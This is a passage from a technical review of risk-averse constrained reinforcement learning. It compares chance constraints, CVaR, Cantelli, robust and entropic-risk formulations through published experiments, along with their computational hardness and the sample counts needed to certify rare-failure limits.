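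They set two alternative limits. The chance constraint allows the total cost to reach 3 in at most 5% of runs, while the CVaR limit requires the average of the worst 5% of runs to be at most 3. They trained policies with two kinds of algorithm. Policy gradient methods update the policy after complete runs, and actor-critic methods also learn to estimate future costs. These are the results over 10,000 simulated runs for each policy:

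| Algorithm | Limit | Average cost | VaR at 5% | CVaR at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy gradient | None | 1.18 | 4.01 | 4.46 |
| Policy gradient | Chance constraint | 1.99 | 2.00 | 2.06 |
| Policy gradient | CVaR | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Actor-critic | None | 1.11 | 3.22 | 3.33 |
| Actor-critic | Chance constraint | 1.82 | 2.30 | 4.01 |
| Actor-critic | CVaR | 1.34 | 1.29 | 2.21 |

Every constrained policy met its limit. The last two rows show that some of the increase in average cost was unnecessary, although the paper presents it as the trade-off for a thinner tail. The actor-critic policy trained under the CVaR limit also meets the chance constraint, and its average cost is 0.48 lower than that of the policy trained under that constraint. Training under the looser chance constraint therefore led to a higher average cost and a worse tail, which can only come from failed optimisation.

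Chow and colleagues note that the risk-averse policies stay below the CVaR limit, which they attribute to training that stops at a local optimum. They suggest combining the risk-averse policy with the unconstrained one until the limit is just met. Choosing between the two at random would lower the average cost, but the CVaR of such a mixture is at least as high as the weighted average of the two CVaRs. For the policy gradient methods, linear interpolation between the two CVaRs therefore gives an upper bound of 41% on the unconstrained policy's share, and the share may have to be much smaller.

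The task description suggests that a buyer who accepts the first price pays exactly 1, with no risk, which is better than any policy in the table. If so, the limits don't require any of the increase from 1.18 to 2.00 under the policy gradient methods. This assumes that the paper's price threshold of 5 is a ceiling. The printed formula makes it a floor, but a floor could not produce the reported costs.

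In a second task, the agent chose which advertisements to show to website visitors, using data from a simulator trained on a real company's records. With the policy gradient method, training under a CVaR limit lowered the average discounted number of clicks from 0.40 to 0.29 and raised the reported CVaR from 0.04 to 0.13. With the actor-critic method, the average fell from 0.58 to 0.25 and the reported CVaR rose from 0 to 0.14.

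However, these CVaR values are consistent with averages over all visitors except the best 5%, and can't be averages over the worst 5%. Every click counts for at least 0.75 after discounting, so an average of 0.29 means that more than 60% of visitors never click, and the worst 5% must average zero. The experiment therefore shows a trade-off between the most active visitors and everyone else, and is poor evidence of how much protecting against rare bad outcomes reduces performance.

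### A limit based on the mean and variance

Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization*, designed their algorithm, Canary, to be cautious. It replaces a chance constraint with a condition on the mean μ and standard deviation s of a run's total cost. Cantelli's inequality states that for any distribution with this mean and standard deviation, the probability of reaching a cost limit ℓ above the mean is at most

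s² / (s² + (ℓ − μ)²).

To keep this bound at or below δ, the mean must be at least s√(1/δ − 1) below the limit. For a violation probability of 2%, this margin is seven standard deviations. No bound that uses only the mean and variance can be tighter.

In the aim-point task, the condition would require a margin of 9.95σ for a 1% limit, more than four times the margin under the exact chance constraint. With normal noise, the agent would then enter the region about once in 10²³ landings. The margin has to be this wide because the condition also covers an error that carries the agent 9.95σ towards the region in 1% of landings and barely moves it in the rest.

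The experiments compared Canary with four other algorithms on three simulated tasks, with 30 training runs per algorithm. In EcoAnt, a four-legged robot tries to run fast with a limited battery, and the cost limit is 150. In PointGoal, a robot heads for a target among hazards, with a cost limit of 100. In IcyLake, an agent crosses a four-by-four grid where each visit to an icy tile adds 1 to the cost, and the limit is 5.5. The target was to exceed the limit in at most 2% of runs. Each table cell gives the average return and the share of runs over the limit, both measured in the second half of training.

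| Algorithm | What it limits | EcoAnt | PointGoal | IcyLake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Nothing | 1,321 / 69.4% | 69.0 / 51.2% | 1.00 / 30.8% |
| CPO | Violation probability | 203 / 3.0% | 12.1 / 6.0% | 0.96 / 4.1% |
| CPPO | CVaR | 48 / 4.8% | 7.3 / 4.5% | 1.00 / 35.4% |
| CVaR-CPO | CVaR | 123 / 3.8% | 6.4 / 1.5% | 0.93 / 2.0% |
| Canary | Mean and variance | 81 / 0.2% | 4.0 / 1.1% | 0.67 / 1.6% |

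Any policy that meets the Cantelli condition also meets the CVaR limit, and any policy that meets the CVaR limit also meets the chance constraint. With perfect optimisation, CPO would therefore earn at least as much as CVaR-CPO, which would earn at least as much as Canary. The returns follow this order in all three tasks. But CPO exceeded the 2% limit every time, so part of its lead comes from taking more risk than the designer allowed.

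Caution can't explain some of the differences in performance. In EcoAnt, CPO got more reward than either CVaR algorithm and also broke the limit less often, though the CVaR algorithms may have exceeded it by smaller amounts, which the comparison doesn't report. Both CVaR algorithms exceeded the 2% target, so they also failed to meet their own stricter CVaR limit. In IcyLake, CPPO broke the limit slightly more often than PPO, which wasn't constrained by it.

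Tangri and Calliess separate two sources of Canary's extra caution, the optimiser and the Cantelli inequality. If a training run ends well inside the Cantelli condition, the optimiser has left part of its allowance unused. If it ends at or beyond the edge of the condition and still violates the limit in less than 2% of runs, the extra caution comes from the inequality. In EcoAnt and PointGoal, all 30 training runs ended beyond the edge, with the average cost typically 6.1 and 5.0 standard deviations below the limit, respectively, instead of the seven that the condition requires. In IcyLake, 22 of the 30 ended inside, so both sources contributed.

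This separation explains why Canary's violation probability was so low, but it doesn't fully explain the low return. A policy that only just meets the condition can still earn less than another policy with the same risk, and nobody knows the highest return achievable at a 2% violation probability in these tasks. IcyLake gives a rough indication, because CVaR-CPO earned 0.93 there with an average violation probability of 2.0%. Canary, at 0.67, therefore seems to give up much more return than the limit requires. However, only 53% of the CVaR-CPO training runs stayed within 2%, compared with 87% for Canary, and a designer who can train only once may accept a lower return for that reliability.

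The wide bound was also less excessive than it looks in the aim-point task. If costs had been normally distributed, an average 6.1 standard deviations below the limit would have meant about one violation in a billion runs, but EcoAnt had about one in 500. In a separate test on IcyLake with a cost limit of 15, Canary's violation probability was between a quarter and a half of the target.

### Expected cost and CVaR in the same algorithm

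A cleaner comparison changes only the formulation within the same algorithm. Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, made this comparison on two simulated robots with a speed limit, the two-legged HalfCheetah and the one-legged Hopper. Each run lasted up to 1,000 steps, with a budget of 25 steps spent above the speed limit. One version of the algorithm penalised the average predicted cost, and the other penalised the average of the highest quarter of predicted costs. Both used the same multiplier, which the researchers set for each task.

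Both versions kept the CVaR of the worst 10% of runs within 25 in all three training runs on both tasks. On Hopper, the version that penalised average cost also had the higher return. CVaR therefore had no advantage over an ordinary penalty of suitable size on these tasks. SAC-Lagrangian, a standard algorithm with a limit on expected cost, earned 1,164 on Hopper with a CVaR of 97, while the full CVaR algorithm earned 2,877 with a CVaR of 1. Comparing only those two algorithms would have greatly overstated the benefit of the CVaR formulation.

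In navigation tasks with many hazards, none of the tested algorithms kept CVaR within the budget. On PointGoal1, the best standard algorithm had a return of 25.7, an average cost of 47 and a CVaR of 110. Another, CPO, met the budget on average with a cost of 19, but its CVaR was 139 and its return only 2.9. Under four stricter kinds of constraint, including a record of the remaining budget and a CVaR estimate for each state and action, return fell towards zero as the constraint grew stronger, while CVaR stayed above about 130.

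The strictly constrained policies were both less safe and less productive than the best standard one, so caution alone doesn't explain their low reward. If the robot starts outside the hazards, it could have earned roughly zero reward and incurred no cost by standing still. Failed optimisation must therefore explain at least part of the result. Tetteh and Fleming say that their experiments don't isolate the cause, and suggest that the hazards may lie where the robot has to go. The tests used deterministic policies and a new layout for each run, so the variation in cost came from the layouts and is only indirect evidence about execution noise.

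A budget for CVaR is stricter than the same budget for average cost. Keswani, Jain and Bhattacharyya (2026), in *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic*, prove that an algorithm that adjusts its multiplier by comparing CVaR with the budget always raises it at least as much as one that uses average cost. They also show that if costs are never negative, CVaR is at most the average cost divided by the fraction of worst runs it covers. Limiting the average to 2.5 therefore guarantees a CVaR of at most 25 over the worst 10% of runs. On the PointPush1 task, Tetteh and Fleming's own algorithm had an average cost of 20 and a CVaR of 204. This is about the highest possible ratio, so nearly all the cost came from one run in ten. On the speed-limit tasks, some standard algorithms met the CVaR budget when the researchers gave them a lower budget for average cost, but they tried this with only one training run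 per setting.

A constraint sometimes raises the return. In *Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents*, Lee, Saglam and colleagues (2025) report no violations in their navigation tasks. In one of these tasks, where the robot pushes an object, the constrained agent also earned a higher reward than an unconstrained agent. The unconstrained agent could have used the same policy, so its training had missed a better one. Similarly, Nie and colleagues' walker scored higher after worst-case training, even without disturbances.

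*Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation* (He, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared several algorithms, all rebuilt on TD3. A wheeled robot had to cross a simulated 10-metre arena with eight obstacles. Each step within 0.5 metres of an obstacle had a cost of 1, and coming within 0.4 metres counted as a collision and ended the run.

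| Algorithm | What it limits | Success | Collisions | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TD3 | Nothing | 76.7% | 15.0% | Not reported |
| SAC-Lagrangian | Expected cost | 64.0% | 36.0% | 3.52 |
| RCPO | Expected cost | 90.0% | 4.0% | 1.17 |
| WCSAC | CVaR | 88.0% | 12.0% | 1.79 |
| CVaR-CPO | CVaR | 76.0% | 24.0% | 3.22 |
| VIA (He and colleagues) | CVaR | 98.3% | 1.7% | 1.52 |

Collision rates range from 4% to 36% under a limit on expected cost and from 1.7% to 24% under a limit on CVaR, so the formulation an algorithm uses is a poor guide to how well it will do. RCPO, which limits expected cost, had fewer collisions than two of the three CVaR algorithms and the lowest average cost of any algorithm. The difference between RCPO and VIA is uncertain because success rates varied by several percentage points across the five training runs.

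He and colleagues also varied the tail fraction within VIA while keeping its cost limit at 10. When the limit applied to the worst 90% of runs, which is close to limiting the average, 12% of runs ended in a collision and 86% succeeded. When it applied to the worst 10%, 1.7% ended in a collision and 98.3% succeeded. A smaller tail fraction makes the same numerical limit stricter, so this test measures the effect of requiring more caution. The extra caution improved performance here because a collision ends the run before the robot reaches its goal.

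The results don't include CVaR, so they can't show whether VIA met its limit or how much of its allowance it left unused. VIA's multiplier also depends on VaR plus the average cost, which is a rough substitute for CVaR. In 500 trials on a real robot, VIA's collision rate rose from 1.7% to 8%, a larger change than the difference between VIA and RCPO in simulation.

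## How hard is each formulation to compute and to learn?

If the planner knows the noise, an expected penalty is the easiest rule to compute. Most of the others are harder because the best action can depend on what has already happened in the run. If the agent has to learn the noise from samples, every rule has the same difficulty near a region the agent usually avoids, because entries are so rare that measuring them takes many samples.

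### Expected penalties and limits on averages

The average total cost of a run is the cost so far plus the average cost still to come. The agent's next action can't change the cost so far, so the agent can choose the best action without a record of it. This is why the Bellman equation works for expected penalties. With 100 states and four actions, there are 4^100, or about 10^60, ways to assign an action to every state, but the recursion only has to compare four actions in one state at a time. If the penalty applies only to the first entry and the run then continues, the state must also record whether the agent has already entered, which at most doubles the number of states.

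A limit on an expected total is slightly harder, because risk taken in one state uses up allowance that another state could have used. The planner can handle all states together by working with visits instead of actions. Let x(s, u) be the average number of times per run that the agent takes action u in state s, and let μ(s) be the probability that the run starts in s. Departures from each state must equal starts plus arrivals:

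Σ x(s, u) = μ(s) + Σ P(s | s′, u′) x(s′, u′),

where the first sum runs over the actions in s and the second over all states and actions. The average cost of a run is the sum of c(s, u) x(s, u), and the average number of entries is a similar sum. As Lu and Yi (2026), in *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates*, point out, limits of this kind are linear in the visits, so a constrained MDP with known transitions is a linear program. Algorithms can solve such programs in polynomial time, meaning that the time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. The agent then takes each action in proportion to its share of the visits to that state.

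### Ruling out randomisation

The solution to the linear program may split the visits to a state between two actions, in which case the policy chooses between them at random. Requiring one fixed action in every state makes the problem much harder.

Suppose a robot passes three gaps and may take a shortcut at each. The limit is an average of 0.01 entries per run, and an entry doesn't end the run.

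| Gap | Saving from the shortcut | Chance of entry |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 0.6% |
| 2 | 5 | 0.5% |
| 3 | 5 | 0.5% |

Gap 1 has the best ratio of saving to risk, but a robot that takes it cannot take another shortcut without exceeding the risk limit, so it saves only 7. The best fixed choice is gaps 2 and 3, which saves 10. A robot that may randomise can always take gap 1 and take gap 2 in 80% of runs, saving 11 on average.

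With three gaps a planner can try all eight combinations, but with 60 gaps there are about 10^18. Choosing among them is the knapsack problem, which is to find the most valuable set of items within a weight limit. Deciding whether any selection reaches a given value is NP-complete, which means that a computer can check a proposed selection quickly, but no known algorithm finds one quickly in every large case. Constrained MDPs with fixed actions include this problem as a special case, so they are at least as hard. They are also no harder, because a planner can check a proposed policy by solving a set of linear equations.

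### Limits on an accumulated cost

Limiting the probability that a run's total cost exceeds a budget requires state augmentation, as in the method of Jiang and colleagues, because the right action depends on how much of the budget is left. If two robots are in the same place, a shortcut that adds 2 units of heat keeps a robot with 5 units left within its budget but puts a robot with 1 unit left over it.

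Lu and Yi prove that the remaining budget b and the step number h are all the history the planner needs. For a given policy, the probability q of going over budget satisfies

q(s, b, h) = Σ P(s′ | s, u) q(s′, b − w, h + 1),

where w is the cost charged at this step. At the final step, q is 1 if the budget is negative and 0 otherwise. The step number matters because discounting makes the same cost count for less later in the run.

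The planner keeps the table finite by rounding the starting budget down and every charge up, and by stopping once the remaining discounted costs are too small to matter. A policy that passes the rounded test therefore also meets the original limit. The table can still be large. With 1,000 states, a discount factor of 0.95, a budget of 5 and costs of at most 1 per step, the planner needs 106 steps if it allows 0.1 for the costs it cuts off. A rounding unit of 0.001 gives about 4,900 budget levels, so the table must cover about 520 million combinations of state, step and budget level. A coarser unit would shrink the table, but rounding could then overstate each charge by more, and the test would reject more safe policies.

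On the enlarged state, going over budget is a single event at the end of the run. Its probability is then an expected total, so the linear program applies again if the policy may randomise. Lu and Yi show that finding the exact optimal deterministic policy is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as the knapsack problem. Ono and colleagues used Boole's bound instead of the exact probability, and Vulcan uses a stricter test and a search that can stop early.

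A limit on the probability of ever entering a region is simpler because it needs only the binary variable that Schmid and colleagues add to the state.

Even a single decision can be hard to plan under a probability limit if many random errors affect it. *On safe tractable approximations of chance constraints* (Nemirovski, 2012) gives two reasons: the permitted decisions may form a non-convex set, and the violation probability may be hard to calculate. For a weighted sum of independent uniform errors, no algorithm can calculate it to high precision in polynomial time unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. Normal errors are essentially the only general exception. A weighted sum of normal errors is also normal, so for any limit up to 50% the constraint reduces to the margin of zσ.

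### Which sets of possible noise stay tractable

A robust constraint requires the decision to be safe for every error in a set. Nemirovski explains that a linear robust constraint is tractable whenever the set is convex and easy to compute with. He also shows that, under mild conditions, every convex condition that guarantees a linear chance constraint is satisfied is a robust constraint for some such set.

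The choice of set has a large effect on the margin. In the earlier example of 50 uncorrected steps, each with a sideways error of at most 0.1, a box that allows every error to reach its maximum requires a margin of 5. A ball that limits the errors' combined size gives a margin of

0.1 × √50 × √(2 ln 1000) = 2.63,

which guarantees a violation probability of at most 0.1% for any independent errors that average zero and stay within 0.1. Both sets are easy to compute with. If the errors are known to be uniform, about 1.3 is enough.

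In a robust MDP, the backward recursion stays exact if each state-action pair has a separate set of transition laws, a condition called rectangularity. For each pair, the planner then only has to find the law in its set that gives the highest average future loss. If the set is defined by a range for each probability, this law puts as much probability as possible on the worst next state, then on the second worst, and so on. If the set contains all laws within some Kullback–Leibler divergence of an estimate, finding this law is a small convex problem.

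Rectangularity fails when one unknown affects many states. Suppose the wind blows either left or right for a whole run, and the path passes a drop on the left and then a drop on the right. Wind towards a drop causes a fall with probability 4%, and wind away from it never does. The wind can blow towards only one of the drops, so the worst possible risk is 4%. If a recursion picks the worst wind separately in each state, the wind blows towards both drops and the computed risk is 1 − 0.96², or about 7.8%. This is still an upper bound, but it can lead the planner to reject a good route.

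### Two records for static CVaR

The two records described earlier for static CVaR, the cost so far and the current risk level, differ in size and in reliability.

The cost so far works with Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula. Let W(s, y) be the lowest achievable average of the amount by which future costs exceed y. For undiscounted costs,

W(s, y) = min over u of Σ P(s′ | s, u) W(s′, y − c(s, u)).

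The planner then minimises z + W(s₀, z)/α over the starting threshold z, where s₀ is the starting state. This method is correct, but the table may be very large because y can take any value in a wide range.

The risk level tracks how much of the imagined adversary's budget is left. If the adversary doubles the probability of some next state, the level there rises from α to 2α. Because the level lies between 0 and 1, it is easy to divide into a grid. Many later papers adopted this way of tracking the budget from the 2015 algorithm of Chow, Tamar and colleagues. Researchers also believed that one table of levels would give the best policy for every starting α.

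*On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* (Hau, Delage and colleagues, 2023) showed that the risk-level method can fail no matter how fine the grid is. The example has a single decision and uses rewards, so CVaR at 50% is the average of the worst half of outcomes, and higher is better. A run starts in state s1 or s2 with equal probability. In s2 the reward is always 10. In s1 the agent can take action a1, which gives −50 with probability 40% and 100 with probability 60%, or action a2, which always gives 0.

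With a1, the worst half of runs consists of the 20% of runs that get −50 and another 30% that get 10, for an average of −14. With a2, the worst half gets 0. The best policy therefore takes a2 and has a CVaR of 0.

The risk-level method uses the adversary's choice of how much weight to put on s1. In this example, that weight also equals the risk level in s1.

| Weight on s1 | Value with a1 | Value with a2 | Higher of the two |
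|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 40% | −14 | 6 | 6 |
| 60% | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 80% | 22 | 2 | 22 |
| 100% | 40 | 0 | 40 |

The lowest value in each action's column is that action's true CVaR, −14 for a1 and 0 for a2. The method's recursion instead lets the agent pick the better action after seeing the adversary's weight, which gives the last column, and takes the lowest value there, 4. This is higher than any policy can achieve, because a real agent has to choose its action in s1 before the adversary chooses the weight. If the agent chooses a2, the adversary moves all the weight to s1 and lowers the value to 0.

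The two actions also tie at the method's final weight. If the planner picks a1, the agent gets a CVaR of −14 when 0 was possible.

Hau and colleagues found that the risk-level recursion gives the correct CVaR for a fixed policy that does not depend on the risk level. The error appears only when a planner uses the recursion to choose a policy, and they suspect this is why earlier researchers missed it. The failure counts in Chow and colleagues' obstacle experiment are still valid because they come from actual runs, but the routes may not have had the lowest possible CVaR.

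### Why the risk-level table overestimates

Godbout and Durand (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions in Markov Decision Processes*, traced the error to a conflict between the policy and the adversary. They define the evaluation gap as a policy's value in the table minus its true CVaR, and prove that it is never negative when the outcomes are rewards, so the table can overstate a policy's CVaR but not understate it.

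The gap is zero exactly when some worst-case reweighting of the runs fits the table. To fit, it must be possible to assign a risk level to every point in every run so that these conditions all hold:

- The level at the end of a run equals α times the factor by which the adversary raised that run's probability.
- The levels of the possible next states average to the current level.
- The policy, given the assigned level, takes the action that the run contains.

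Their example is a version of Hau and colleagues' problem with a third action in s1. For α = 50%, the risk-level algorithm returns a policy that takes a2 in s1 at levels up to 50% and a1 at higher levels. According to the table, the adversary leaves the level at 50%, so the agent takes a2. The worst half of this agent's runs is every run through s1, but putting all the weight on those runs requires a level of 100% in s1, and at that level the policy would take a1. The table therefore leaves out the reweighting that hurts the agent most. The best action at this α is a3, which the returned policy never takes.

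If a policy ignores the risk level, the condition on actions can't conflict with the others, and the table's value is correct. This agrees with Hau and colleagues' result for fixed policies.

The same example shows that no single deterministic policy based only on the state and the current level can be optimal for every starting level α. The best action in s1 is a2 when α is 25%, a3 when it is 50% and a1 when it is 75%. In all three cases the adversary's best response makes the level in s1 equal to 50%, so the policy would have to take three different actions in the same situation. A better algorithm can't fix this, because the state and current level don't contain enough information to determine the best action. Godbout and Durand recommend training a separate policy for each risk level of interest.

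They describe the cost-so-far method as limited to one starting level too, but a table of W for every threshold y can serve every α. Only the starting threshold z changes, so the limit isn't inherent.

### VaR and payoffs fixed by the final state

A recursion over risk levels does work for VaR. With rewards, VaR at level α is the highest value that a run falls below with probability at most α. An agent can divide α among the possible next states, much as risk allocation divides a joint limit among steps. It chooses the division and the actions to maximize the lowest VaR among those states. The order of these choices doesn't matter because the agent makes both, whereas in CVaR the adversary makes one of them.

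In the two-action example with α = 25%, the agent can allow a 40% chance of a bad result in s1 and up to 10% in s2. Action a1 then has a VaR of 100 in s1 and s2 has a VaR of 10, so the lower of the two is 10. This is correct because a1 falls below 10 in only 20% of runs, while a2 does so in half of them.

CVaR also becomes much easier when the payoff depends only on the state in which a run ends. Křetínský and Meggendorfer (2018), in *Conditional Value-at-Risk for Reachability and Mean Payoff in Markov Decision Processes*, proved that a planner can then combine limits on the average, VaR and CVaR and still find a policy in polynomial time, by solving one linear program for each possible value of the VaR. An agent that only maximises CVaR then needs neither memory nor randomisation. The four-route task meets this condition if every combination of route and outcome has its own final state.

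An agent that must meet several limits at once may have to randomise. In one published example, action a always yields 5, while action b yields 10 with probability 90% and otherwise nothing. The agent needs an average of at least 6 and a CVaR at 5% of at least 2. Action a fails the first limit because its average is 5, and b fails the second because its CVaR is 0. Taking a with probability 75% and b otherwise meets both, with an average of 6 and a CVaR of 2.5. Setting separate CVaR limits on several payoffs, such as damage and delay, makes the problem NP-hard.

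### Entropic risk without memory

Baier and colleagues proved that entropic risk needs neither record when costs are undiscounted. In *Risk-averse Total-reward MDPs with ERM and EVaR*, Su, Grand-Clément and Petrik (2024) extend this to problems that mix positive and negative rewards, provided that the run eventually ends under every policy. If the optimal value is also finite, some optimal policy is stationary and deterministic, and a planner can find it with close variants of the standard methods, including a linear program.

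Discounting, however, makes the best policy depend on the step number. A cost at step t is multiplied by γ^t, which has the same effect as multiplying θ by γ^t, so the agent becomes less averse to risk as the run goes on. With θ = 1 and γ = 0.95, an agent that faces the aim-point task with K = 10 and σ = 1 at the start of a run keeps a margin of 4.20. If it faces the same task 45 steps later, its effective θ is about 0.1 and its margin is about 1.94.

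For an agent that minimises average cost, a discount factor of 0.95 is equivalent to a 5% chance that the run ends after each step. Su and colleagues show that this equivalence does not hold under risk aversion. If every step costs 1, the discounted total is always 20, and so is its entropic risk for any θ. If the run instead ends at random, the average is still 20, but the entropic risk is 74 at θ = 0.05 and infinite once θ exceeds 0.0513. A designer who replaces a random ending with a discount factor can therefore remove most of the risk from the model.

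They also cover entropic value at risk (EVaR), which lets the designer set a tail fraction α instead of θ. For costs, EVaR is the minimum over θ of the entropic risk plus ln(1/α)/θ. It too has a stationary optimal policy in total-reward problems. Hau and colleagues found that an earlier risk-level recursion for EVaR gives wrong values even for a fixed policy, so computing it through entropic risk is safer. Su and colleagues say that EVaR closely approximates VaR and CVaR, but for normal noise at the 1% level, EVaR is 3.03σ, VaR is 2.33σ and CVaR is 2.67σ.

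### Counting rare entries

All of these methods assume that the planner knows the transition probabilities. If the planner can only learn about a region by running the agent and counting entries, the number of runs needed grows in proportion to 1/p, where p is the probability of entering the region.

The expected-penalty objective has a simple recursion, but in the four-route task it is no easier to learn than the alternatives. A learner that tries routes A and B 1,000 times each will see about 50 entries on A and estimate its average penalty well, at about 0.5. On B, where the violation probability is 0.1%, it will see one entry on average, but about 37% of the time it will see none. It will then estimate B's penalty at zero and choose B, although the true average is 1.

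To claim with 95% confidence that p is below 0.1%, a designer needs enough runs without an entry that such a result would have at most a 5% chance if p were 0.1%:

0.999^n ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ 2,995.

The corresponding number for route C, at 0.001%, is about 300,000 runs. If one entry occurs during the test, the requirement for a 0.1% claim rises to about 4,700 runs. A policy that meets the limit can still fail the test. If its true violation probability is 0.05%, half the limit, it has only a 22% chance of completing 2,995 runs without an entry. To pass nine times in ten, it needs a probability of about 0.0035%. Estimating p takes more data than bounding it, since a standard error of 10% of p requires about 100 entries, or 100,000 runs at p = 0.1%.

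The test also has to use runs that were not used to choose the policy. Suppose training produces 1,000 candidate policies, each with a violation probability of 0.2%, and the designer tests each one 3,000 times. Each policy has a 0.25% chance of showing no violations, but the chance that at least one of them shows none is about 92%. If the designer chose that policy, citing the same 3,000 runs as evidence of its safety would be misleading.

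Sampling can also take place before planning. In the scenario approach, which Nemirovski reviews, the planner draws N random errors and looks for the best decision that is safe for all of them. For a convex problem with n decision variables, the result meets a limit δ with confidence 1 − η if

N ≥ (2n/δ) ln(12/δ) + (2/δ) ln(2/η) + 2n.

With ten variables and 95% confidence, the formula gives about 15,000 scenarios for a 1% limit on violation probability and 195,000 for a 0.1% limit. It holds for any noise distribution. But Nemirovski considers the approach far too slow for limits around 0.001% or below, which engineering often requires. He makes the same objection to estimating CVaR by simulation.

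### Learning each step instead of each run

A learner can sometimes estimate the probability of a rare failure from more common events. Suppose an agent slips on 10% of its moves, independently each time, and falls off a cliff only if it slips three times in a row. The probability of a fall in three moves is 0.1%, so 1,000 three-move attempts produce about one fall. But 1,000 single moves produce about 100 slips, from which the learner can typically estimate the slip probability as between 9% and 11%. Because slips are independent, it can cube those figures to estimate the probability of a fall as between 0.07% and 0.13%.

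Lu and Yi turn this idea into a method with a guarantee, which they call a Bellman distributional certificate. The learner has a simulator that returns a random next state for any state and action. The learner draws the same number of samples for every state-action pair and builds a set of transition laws consistent with each pair's samples. For any policy, it then runs the recursion for the probability of going over budget, using at every step the law in the set that makes this most likely. If the sets contain the true laws, the recursion gives an upper bound on the true violation probability. Among the policies whose bound is within a slightly tightened limit, the learner chooses the one with the highest estimated reward. If no policy qualifies, it returns "unresolved".

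The same samples certify every policy at once, including one that the learner picks after looking at the data, so the problem of the 1,000 candidates doesn't arise. With S states and A actions, the number of samples they prove sufficient grows as

S·A × [ 1/((1 − γ)³ε²) + 1/((1 − γ)ρ²) ],

up to constants and logarithmic factors. Here ε is the permitted loss of reward, in comparison with the best policy whose violation probability (in the rounded test) is at least ρ below the limit. The first term is the usual number for learning an ordinary discounted MDP. The second is the extra price of certifying safety. Lu and Yi also prove a lower bound of the same form, so no method can do much better on the hardest problems.

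The safety term can be much larger than the first term when the limit is strict. With γ = 0.95 and ε = 0.5, the first term is 32,000. The safety term is 8,000 for a limit of 15% and ρ = 5%. For a limit of 0.1%, ρ has to be below 0.1%, and at ρ = 0.05% the safety term is 80 million. These figures omit the constants, so they show only how the requirement grows. The lower bound also doesn't imply that every problem with a strict limit needs this many samples.

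The result depends on two large assumptions. The learner has access to a planner that finds a near-optimal certified policy, and Lu and Yi don't claim that such a planner can run in polynomial time. The number of possible next states for each action must also have a small, known upper bound. Replacement noise in a grid meets this condition, but normally distributed displacement doesn't unless the designer truncates it and divides the landing points into cells.

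The main experiment simulated a battery in a standard test power network with 14 connection points. The battery could charge, discharge or stay idle, and the probability that accumulated line overloads exceeded a budget of 0.3 had to be at most 15%. The comparison method limited the average accumulated overload to 0.15 × 0.3 = 0.045, a stricter condition that guarantees the same probability limit by Markov's inequality.

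| Samples per state and action | Certificate method | Limit on average overload |
|---|---|---|
| 1,500 | A policy in 59 of 60 trials | No policy |
| 5,000 | The best policy in all 60 trials, return 4.464 | No policy |
| 20,000 | Not reported | Average return 4.453 |
| 1,000,000 | Not reported | Average return 4.455 |

The certificate method needed far fewer samples, but the returns differed by only about 0.2%. The experiment also didn't test the two hardest cases, large problems and rare events, because its problem was small enough to find the exact best policy and its limit was 15%.

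A second algorithm learns from sampled runs, without a model of each step. It adjusts a randomised policy, then validates it on fresh runs and rejects it if the estimated violation probability plus ρ/2 exceeds the limit. For one constraint and 95% confidence, the validation formula requires about 3,000 runs at ρ = 5% but 29.5 million at ρ = 0.05%. Because the formula has to hold for any violation probability, it requires more runs than necessary for policies that almost never violate the constraint. The test that requires 2,995 runs without a violation could approve such a policy at a 0.1% limit with far less data. Training guarantees only an approximate local optimum, and the resulting policy may fail validation.

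### The sampling price of entropic risk

Entropic risk is easy to plan with, but it can be very hard to learn. Bahrami, Mortensen and Talebi (2026), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Recursive Entropic Risk Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model*, study the version that applies the risk measure again at every step, with a discount factor and rewards between 0 and 1. This version has a stationary optimal policy even with discounting. To estimate the value of every state and action to within ε, their method needs a number of samples that grows as

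S·A × exp(θ/(1 − γ)) / ((1 − γ)²θ²ε²),

again up to constants and logarithms. The best earlier guarantee had twice the exponent. An existing lower bound has the same exponential factor and lacks only the (1 − γ)² in the denominator, so the exponential growth is unavoidable. Learning a near-optimal policy, as opposed to the values, adds a further factor of at most 1/(1 − γ)² to their guarantee.

With γ = 0.95 and θ = 0.5, the exponential factor is e^10, or about 22,000. Without the factor S·A/ε², the upper bound is about 35 million and the lower bound about 88,000, compared with 8,000 for an agent that maximises average reward. At γ = 0.99, the exponential factor alone is about 5 × 10^21.

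The exponential comes from the weight on bad outcomes. When γ is 0.95, total rewards can range from 0 to 20, and at θ = 0.5 an outcome of 0 gets e^10, or about 22,000, times the weight of an outcome of 20. An event with a probability of 1 in 22,000 can therefore matter as much as everything else combined, and a learner needs about 22,000 samples to see it once. The formulas grow without limit as θ approaches zero, where the ordinary bound applies, so they are informative only for substantial risk aversion.

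| Formulation | What the policy must remember | Planning with known noise | Learning from samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected penalty | Nothing, or whether it has already entered | Bellman recursion, polynomial time | About 1/p runs to see one entry |
| Limit on an expected total | Nothing, but may need to randomise | Linear program; NP-complete with fixed actions | As above, and harder when the best policy is close to the limit |
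| Limit on the probability of exceeding a budget | Remaining budget, and the step if costs are discounted | Linear program on a much larger state; NP-hard for deterministic policies | Safety term grows as 1/ρ² in the general bound |
| VaR | Current risk level | Recursion over risk levels is exact | Depends on how precisely the learner can estimate probabilities near α |
| Static CVaR | Cost so far | Exact with recorded costs; the risk-level recursion can fail; polynomial if only the final state matters | Only the worst fraction α of runs is informative |
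| Entropic risk | Nothing for total cost; the step if static and discounted | Recursion on exponentials, if the value is finite | Exponential in θ/(1 − γ) for the recursive version |
| Worst case or robust | Nothing, if each state and action has its own set | Recursion with one small problem per state and action | No number of runs proves that an outcome is impossible |

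## What happens when the penalty, the boundary or the noise model is wrong?

Each rule depends on inputs that the designer may get wrong. Every rule needs the region's boundary, and all need the noise distribution except the worst-case rule, which needs a bound on the noise. The expected-penalty objective also needs a penalty for entering the region, the CVaR objective needs that penalty and a tail fraction, and a chance constraint needs an acceptable probability of entry.

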